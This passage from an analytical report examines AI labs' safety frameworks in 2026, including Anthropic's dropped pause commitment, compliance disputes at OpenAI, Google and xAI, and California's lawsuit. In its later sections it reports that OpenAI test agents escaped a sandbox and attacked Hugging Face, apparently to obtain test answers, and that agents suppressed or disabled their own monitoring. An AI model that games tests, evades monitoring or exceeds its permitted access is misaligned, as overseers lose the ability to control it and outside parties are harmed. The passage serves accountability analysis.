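| If required safeguards aren't ready | Pause scaling or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training of comparable ones | No commitment to pause; publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead |
| When Anthropic can do less | In an "extreme emergency" | If a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards | By default, unless rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
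| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic will define them before it needs them | Required but mostly undefined | Recommended for the whole industry |

The change in the second row is easy to overlook. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals raise theirs. For example, it used to require protection against theft by government hackers for its most capable future models, and now only recommends this to the industry as a whole.

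Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations, and its yearly outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost commitment. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals that it says aren't "hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. Outside experts must review a report only if Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text and the model is "highly capable", meaning that it could fully automate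 or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. None of Anthropic's models met that definition in February 2026, but the company was already running trial reviews.

Some Roadmap goals are harder than others. One was to launch "moonshot" security research projects. Anthropic had done this by April and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Another was to develop an in-house method of bypassing its models' safeguards that worked at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so it could have missed this goal, but it also chose the goal, ran the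 comparison and judged the result itself.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which is much weaker than promising to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This is probably the most useful of the later changes, because managers no longer have the only say. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

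### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

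Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show the model was under it. This worked for ASL-3, which Anthropic adopted as a precaution and could manage. At higher levels, the same rule might have made Anthropic pause for years over a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else. Karnofsky expects labs to spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. He thinks a lab that paused alone during that time would look alarmist, and its rivals would carry on.

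Anthropic had hoped that governments and other labs would act once models reached dangerous levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks, and California and New York began to require them, but Anthropic found little interest in safety at the federal level. It also argues that no company could build some of the higher safeguards alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which describes SL5, the security level aimed at the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". That example proves less than it seems to. Williams and Freund match Anthropic's next security standard, ASL-4, with RAND's SL4, one level lower. (Anthropic had said that its most advanced models might need more than ASL-4.)

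Karnofsky argues that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to assess its models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he thinks Anthropic's judgments were reasonable. Removing the requirement to slow down or stop should make it easier to report that a model has crossed a threshold. But if commercial pressure can distort a lab's assessment of its models, it can also distort the decision to release them, and version 3.0 leaves that decision almost entirely to Anthropic.

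Anthropic and Karnofsky don't fully agree about what prompted the change. Anthropic partly blames an "anti-regulatory political climate". Karnofsky doesn't consider that climate new and puts more weight on flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic says it recognized when it wrote the first version that it probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. So although Anthropic did learn something new about its tests, it had already accepted, when it made the promise, the risk that others wouldn't act.

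### The people who had relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of this defense. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the commitment, rather than quietly changing it just before a release. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another.

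Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, supplied much of the evidence. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. These are his memories of private conversations, but there is also written evidence. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the 2023 commitment and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

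Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. That suggests he sincerely believed in them, but his sincerity would not make them reliable.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. In a point-by-point reply, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but saw the early commitments as a way to get similar rules into law. He also thought that Habryka's side had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. Still, he wrote that much of the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this "merits criticism".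 Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

According to Thomas, staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, and many could see drafts at least three months before its release. People outside the company had no such warning. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2025 because of the pause commitment would have relied on a promise that the company was already preparing to drop. This doesn't show how many people relied on the commitment, or would have acted differently had they known.

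### Outside verdicts

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0, but came to see it more favorably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which in its view would have prevented it from doing useful safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option, and they value the Risk Reports because no other lab explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

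They also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A report concluding that a model is too dangerous won't cause the same alarm as a pause. Other labs may copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. And Anthropic could easily have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. That last criticism seems hard to answer, since neither promise depends on what rivals do.

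Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more critical. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing. She had long thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, so she saw the change as a smaller loss.

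The dispute returned in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pause commitment. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the organizers published the statement the day before the offering and that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic had spread well beyond its usual critics. The signatures add little evidence about why the company changed its policy, because most signatories knew no more about that than other outsiders.

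Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered a similar criticism in October. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode had listed nine actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated concerns. They included version 3.0 and a separate compliance framework, which Calvin considered weaker because it put no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of nine decisions that had helped safety to Anthropic's disadvantage. Twelve days after the November statement, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

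### Applying the seven tests

The seven tests for telling principled disagreement from strategic backsliding give different answers about version 3.0.

1. Did Anthropic object before the promise began to cost it anything? Partly. Karnofsky started arguing for the change in February 2025, and no model had yet reached the levels that would have required ASL-4. But Anthropic published its objections only in February 2026. Two weeks earlier it had said that it was becoming hard to rule out that its latest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of the policy's thresholds. Version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required a detailed argument that the model was safe, not a pause, so Anthropic wasn't escaping an immediate stop.

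2. Are its reasons specific enough to be wrong? Mostly. Biologists can check whether the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic says, and security experts can judge which protections are feasible. The complaint about the political climate is vaguer.

3. Did it offer a substitute of similar strength? No. The Risk Reports add information that the old policy didn't provide, but nothing in version 3.0 requires Anthropic to stop. The strongest safeguards now depend on action by the whole industry, which may never come.

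4. Did it take the same position before every audience? Karnofsky seems to have done so, but Anthropic didn't. Some employees described the policy as binding while others worked on replacing it. In May 2025 the company still called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Even in September 2026, Anthropic answered a departing researcher's criticism by pointing to the policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described as setting out "when to slow development". That may be the newspaper's wording, but it no longer fits the policy well.

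5. Has it accepted costs for its position? Not for this one. Anthropic's view that a lab shouldn't promise to stop alone has so far suited its business. It has accepted costs for safety in other ways. It had its powerful Mythos models by February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. The delay shows that Anthropic can hold back a model without a pause commitment. It also means that Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month that it first had a much stronger model to sell, although drafts of version 3.0 were already circulating by then.

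6. Will it let outsiders judge? To some extent. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than before, and the trust can now ask for outside reviews. But the policy itself rarely requires one.

7. Does the objection end when someone meets it? Nobody has met it yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that the company would do "as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing on catastrophic risks. They aren't all doing so, and Anthropic would be the judge of whether they were. Its conduct on laws that would bind every lab is the closest available evidence.

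Anthropic does better on the tests of its arguments than on the tests of what it offered in return and what it had told people. This is more consistent with leaders who honestly changed their minds, but were content to let others keep believing the old promise while it was useful, than with leaders who invented reasons for a decision they had made to increase sales.

### Three questions that people run together

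People arguing about version 3.0 often mix up whether the change was wise, whether Anthropic broke a promise, and whether its motive was strategic. Habryka separates the first two questions. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for breaking its word.

The change was probably wiser than keeping a commitment that Anthropic's leaders no longer meant to honor. Legislators who wrongly believed that the company would stop could have relied on it to do so at the worst possible time. But the old policy also did some good. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit it with pushing the company to build better defenses against misuse, because teams across the company had to treat those defenses as a requirement for launching a model. Karnofsky thinks that public goals and fear of embarrassment can have the same effect. It is too early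 to know whether he is right, but if he is wrong, future safeguards will be weaker because of the change.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it didn't break the policy's rules, but it did break a promise in the ordinary sense. It had written "we commit to pause", its staff had told people to take this seriously, and some people did. The policy had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of something a particular rival had done or was about to do, and required it to admit the danger publicly and press for regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause, so the clause does little to excuse it. Some employees had understood all along that the commitments could change, but many readers never heard about that reservation, so it doesn't do much to excuse the company either.

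The motive is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic's theory of safety aligns its commercial interests with its principles. Anthropic believes it can do the most good by staying at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence other labs. If that is true, falling behind would hurt both its revenue and the world's safety. But a purely commercial lab would also want to stay at the frontier, and would find the same theory convenient. Kaplan has said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", so the competitive disadvantage of keeping the promise was clearly part of the reason for dropping it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if its leaders had thought a pause would make people safer but ruin the company.

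### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI moved to a looser standard, which required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. It also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

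This was stricter than Anthropic's old clause in one respect, since OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cited. That isn't a high standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. The promise to announce the change is more useful, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause and could ask for its evidence.

Google DeepMind's commitment was softer from the start. In May 2024 it wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, but it could take other measures instead. In later versions of the framework, its response "may involve" such a hold. Google DeepMind has also said its use of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

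Meta's 2025 framework also makes its commitment depend on competitors, but less openly. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. If a rival carelessly released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would no longer be unique in that way, and Meta could be free of its promise without having to invoke an exception or tell anyone. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another that is just as capable. But a second dangerous model may be cheaper or easier to misuse than the first.

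The AI Safety Index criticizes all four companies, but their original promises differed in strength, and Anthropic retreated further from its promise than Google DeepMind did. Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards when a competitor does can also trigger one another. If every lab has such a clause, the least careful lab can end up setting the standard for the rest, even if each of the others would have preferred to keep its promise.

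## Disputes over whether labs followed their own rules

When someone accuses a lab of breaching a framework it hasn't changed, outsiders have to work out what the text required and what the lab did. The lab usually knows far more about both. Three of the main disputes of 2026 involve OpenAI. It publishes long frameworks and detailed system cards (the reports that accompany its new models), which give critics more to check, so the number of disputes doesn't show that it is the least reliable lab. By early December, no court or regulator had publicly decided any of the three.

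### OpenAI's coding model

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets several requirements for models with that rating, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before the company uses them internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

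The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke both its framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI gave a fuller defense in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said this model hadn't shown that ability.

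The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear beside the High cyber threshold, but in the column that describes risks, not the one that lists safeguards. OpenAI warns there that outsiders could use the model to launch more attacks, and that a model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards against misuse address the first risk, and the safeguards against misalignment address the second. If a model can't act alone for long, the second risk hardly arises, and it would be reasonable not to guard against it.

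But the requirement itself contains no such condition, and an appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. The appendix, which OpenAI calls illustrative, lists several ways to satisfy the requirement. One is to show, with tests of long-range autonomy, that the model can't act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy would never have to meet the requirement, so there would be little point in listing this option. Another line of the framework is ambiguous. In discussing long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any tracked category, which could mean every such model or only the autonomous ones.

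On balance, the critics have the better reading of the text, though Nathan Calvin of Encode went a little too far when he told his followers that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's explanation of what its staff meant is believable, but they didn't write that meaning down.

The two readings differ mainly in who has to prove what. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model couldn't act alone, while on OpenAI's, the safeguards weren't needed until there was evidence that it could. This matters because OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. For hacking ability, by contrast, OpenAI rated the model High because it couldn't rule that rating out.

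The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI could fairly say that the model's autonomy was unproven, but it couldn't rule it out.

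OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue, because OpenAI checked the model's activity only afterwards. If the critics are right about the rule, OpenAI would have had to rely on other evidence, such as signs that the model rarely misbehaved.

The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because the framework was almost ten months old and the company announced its interpretation on the day it released the first model to which the rule applied. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI could have done so easily, since SB 53 lets a lab amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Deliberately breaking the rule would have gained it little, so haste or an oversight seems more likely than a plan. Still, an amendment on launch day would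 have looked like a weakened safeguard and attracted more attention than a clarification.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such matters, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

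A finding against OpenAI would show that its practice departed from its policy on one safeguard, but not that the model had harmed anyone or that OpenAI knew it was in breach. Even if the finding favored OpenAI, its rule about what its models might do to the company would still be badly drafted.

### Similar questions at Google and xAI

Google faced a related question a week later, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer, on February 12. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The new version of Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when the Midas Project asked whether Google had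 published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would make Google's first answer wrong. The inference is plausible but unproven, and Gallagher writes from the accuser's side. Some of the jump in the score probably came from longer reasoning rather than the update. If the further evaluations were thorough, Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate the model without publishing anything that would let outsiders check. If Gallagher is right, the more serious finding would be that Google misdescribed which model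 it had released.

More precise rules would prevent some of these disputes, but not all. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding, so the dispute was over which models the rule covered. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit, which may be a coincidence or may be because xAI was aiming for that limit.

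### Three releases without risk tiers

The second OpenAI dispute concerns a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and names as the framework SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI writes that it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable" with tiers from one to three, and reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

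In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not given tiers for any of its three major releases since then: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini found that the system cards didn't mention the tiers and had no sections for the four categories.

OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework rather than the newer document, and it again said it was confident in its compliance. It told the two reporters that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

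That reply is better for some categories than for others, because the two frameworks overlap only in part.

| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | "High" and "Critical" match tiers 2 and 3 almost word for word |
| Weapons | Three | "High" and "Critical" match tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats |
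| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Thresholds for AI that improves itself, but none for deception or escaping oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | None set out | None; OpenAI moved persuasion out of this framework in 2025 |

OpenAI (2026) rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so anyone who compares the two documents can tell that it belongs in tier 3. Leaving out the cybersecurity tier label is therefore close to a clerical error. OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier for manipulation because it hadn't defined any.

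In the relevant category, loss of control, a model belongs in tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection in many kinds of tests, and in tier 3 if monitoring can't reliably rule out that it has escaped human control. If OpenAI had published a tier, readers would therefore have known whether it trusted its own monitoring just after its agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI did include alignment evaluations in Astra's system card, which gave readers some evidence, but they had to draw their own conclusion.

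OpenAI has two arguments worth considering. It wrote in the newer framework that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so the connection predates the accusation. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" also gives it some discretion, particularly over tiers it had called exploratory. But a lab that decides a tier isn't practicable can say so in one sentence, and the reporters found no such explanation. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. In that case, the legal question would be whether its system cards still met SB 53's separate requirement to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

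The Attorney General could settle this by asking for OpenAI's internal assessments. If they contain no loss-of-control tiers and no reason for leaving them out, OpenAI skipped a step it told the state it takes. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

The dispute also shows a drawback of keeping two frameworks, since a lab can answer a question about either one by pointing to the other. Anthropic, too, published a separate document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. A lab may reasonably want one text for its legal duties and another that its researchers can revise freely.

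### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. People disagree about how dangerous OpenAI should have rated the models, whether it had misled the public about its monitoring, and whether it has cooperated with investigators.

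The disputed rating affects whether a pause commitment applies. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

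A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models met this definition on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. That doubt affects only the first criterion. Judging the second requires knowing how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was, and OpenAI is much better placed to judge the attack than anyone outside the company.

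OpenAI released Astra in September and called it its first model to reach the Critical level. This implies that OpenAI hadn't rated the July models Critical, unless the unreleased one was an early version of Astra. If the July models were Critical and OpenAI kept developing them without the required safeguards, it broke the strongest promise in its framework. If they weren't, the threshold is higher than many readers would have guessed, because a model can attack another company for days without triggering that promise.

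The incident also revived the dispute over the coding model. Johnston pointed out that agents that had operated on their own for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. These were newer models, so their behavior doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it does remove OpenAI's main reason for not applying the safeguards.

### California's lawsuit

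California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. These claims are allegations until a court rules on them. The attack lasted about two and a half days and, according to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face.

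That last point is the easiest to believe because Bonta attributes it to OpenAI. Staff who were watching constantly should have noticed an attack by hundreds of agents before the victim told them. But "constant oversight" is Bonta's summary, and a court will want OpenAI's exact words. OpenAI had said in its February system card that its monitoring of internal coding work was a check after the fact and didn't prevent harm, so a careful reader wouldn't have expected constant supervision. The card covered employees' use of the coding model, though, and OpenAI may have described its test environments in stronger terms.

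Bonta also cites OpenAI's later disclosure, in October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This supports the claim that the monitoring was weak, but not the more serious claim that OpenAI knew this when it reassured the public. Evidence for that would have to come from internal records.

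Bonta's office opened its investigation in September. Duball reports that the office announced at the start of October that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

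OpenAI said on September 30 that it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about its models' misbehavior. Nobody has confirmed that the few dozen messages were copies of those notices, but if they were, the state received fewer than half of what the company had already sent to others. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. Companies often take months to hand over large sets of documents, so a small first response isn't proof of obstruction.

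OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, and to safeguards it had strengthened. There is evidence that other labs share the problem. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

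The reply is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it doesn't answer the allegation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests. If every lab has trouble controlling its agents, each has more reason not to promise that it can. The subpoena allegation isn't about an industry-wide problem. After the incident, OpenAI had asked California to make SB 53 stricter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, so it should find it easier than most companies to answer the state's questions.

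Bonta also has a stake in the dispute. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he announced that he had secured concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring that ensured "safety will be prioritized". The July incident made that assurance look doubtful, which gives him a reason to be seen acting firmly. The concessions also mean that at least one of OpenAI's safety promises was part of a negotiation with a public official, who has more power to hold the company to it than the readers of a blog post do.

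Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News reports up to early December mentioned no formal court answer from OpenAI and no ruling.

If Bonta proves the claim about monitoring, it would be stronger evidence of unreliability than either dispute over frameworks. OpenAI would have told the public that a safeguard was working when it wasn't, and unclear wording could not explain that. Proof that OpenAI withheld what the subpoenas required would damage its credibility even more.

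### How deception law can enforce a voluntary promise

Bonta's complaint is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the public. Neither depends on a lab having a safety framework. The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. SB 53, by contrast, excuses some false statements that a lab made reasonably and in good faith.

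A lab doesn't have to publish a description of its monitoring, but if it does, customers may rely on that description when they choose a product. If the lab's practice differs materially from the description, an official can argue that the description was deceptive. A judge can then order the lab to change its practice, and the lab would violate the order if it did the same thing again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive practices, has applied this method to privacy since the late 1990s. Most American websites had no general duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could pursue those that published one and broke it. Facebook settled such a case and accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order, far more than a lab would pay under SB 53.

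The FTC may be starting to look at AI labs in a similar way. Duball cites press reports from the end of September of a widening FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry only requests information and may end without any charge. State officials have been more open about their reasons. In August, Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in telling OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama, which had joined the letter, issued its own subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bird and Alabama's Attorney General are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so party politics is not a good explanation for the pressure on OpenAI.

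Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They can ask for a court order but not civil penalties, and as private plaintiffs, they must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult.

The nonprofits use the companies' words differently in their suit than Bonta does in his. The introduction to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and says little about broken promises. The nonprofits allege that the companies know their systems are dangerous, have no reliable way to control them, and carry on anyway. If they win, the companies' candid warnings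 about risk will have helped establish their liability.

Enforcing safety commitments through the courts may lead labs to disclose less. Bonta cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and its admission about the 80 incidents. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish fewer warnings, describe its safeguards more vaguely and count fewer events as incidents. Laws that require specific disclosures, as SB 53 does, limit how far a lab can do this.

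Deception law also fits some promises poorly. A sentence like "We build for safety at every step", from OpenAI's framework, is too vague to prove false. A promise about the future isn't deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind, so a lab that openly drops a commitment, as Anthropic did, is harder to sue than one that leaves the commitment on its website and ignores it.

Bonta's case also may not establish whether OpenAI kept its commitments. A judge could rule that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance without deciding whether the company had misled anyone. The parties could also settle, and companies that settle such cases usually don't admit wrongdoing.

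### Legitimate reasons to resist

A lab can have good reasons to refuse some of what an investigator asks for. Documents about an escaped agent may describe how the lab trains its models, which competitors would like to know. They may also describe unfixed security flaws at the lab or at the organizations its agents attacked. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact published results to protect intellectual property or safety, and the company's February system card left out details that could have helped attackers. The company also has a right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

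These reasons are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A monitoring system's design could be a trade secret, but how often agents escaped, when they did, and how long staff took to notice usually couldn't be. Security is a strong reason not to publish a flaw. It is a weaker reason to withhold the flaw from a state investigator, who can be required to protect the information, although government offices also leak and get hacked.

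Requests can also be too broad. Bonta's complaint refers to the "full universe of incidents", and people could disagree about what belongs in it. It clearly includes an agent taking over another company's server, but it may not include an agent trying a forbidden command during a test and failing. A large lab could have many such failed attempts, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would leave out most of them. OpenAI could reasonably ask the state to narrow such a request, particularly when other states are investigating and could use the same documents.

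How a lab resists is more informative than whether it resists. A lab can list what it is withholding and why, suggest a narrower search, or hand over sensitive files under a confidentiality order. If the dispute continues, a judge can read the disputed documents in private. Each of these steps takes the lab some time and lets someone else test its objection, so a lab with something to hide has more to lose by offering them. Bonta's complaint gives only the state's account of what OpenAI did. If OpenAI made such offers before November 16, it can show them to the court, and the charge of stonewalling will look unfair.

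## Labs' positions on laws and the costs they accept

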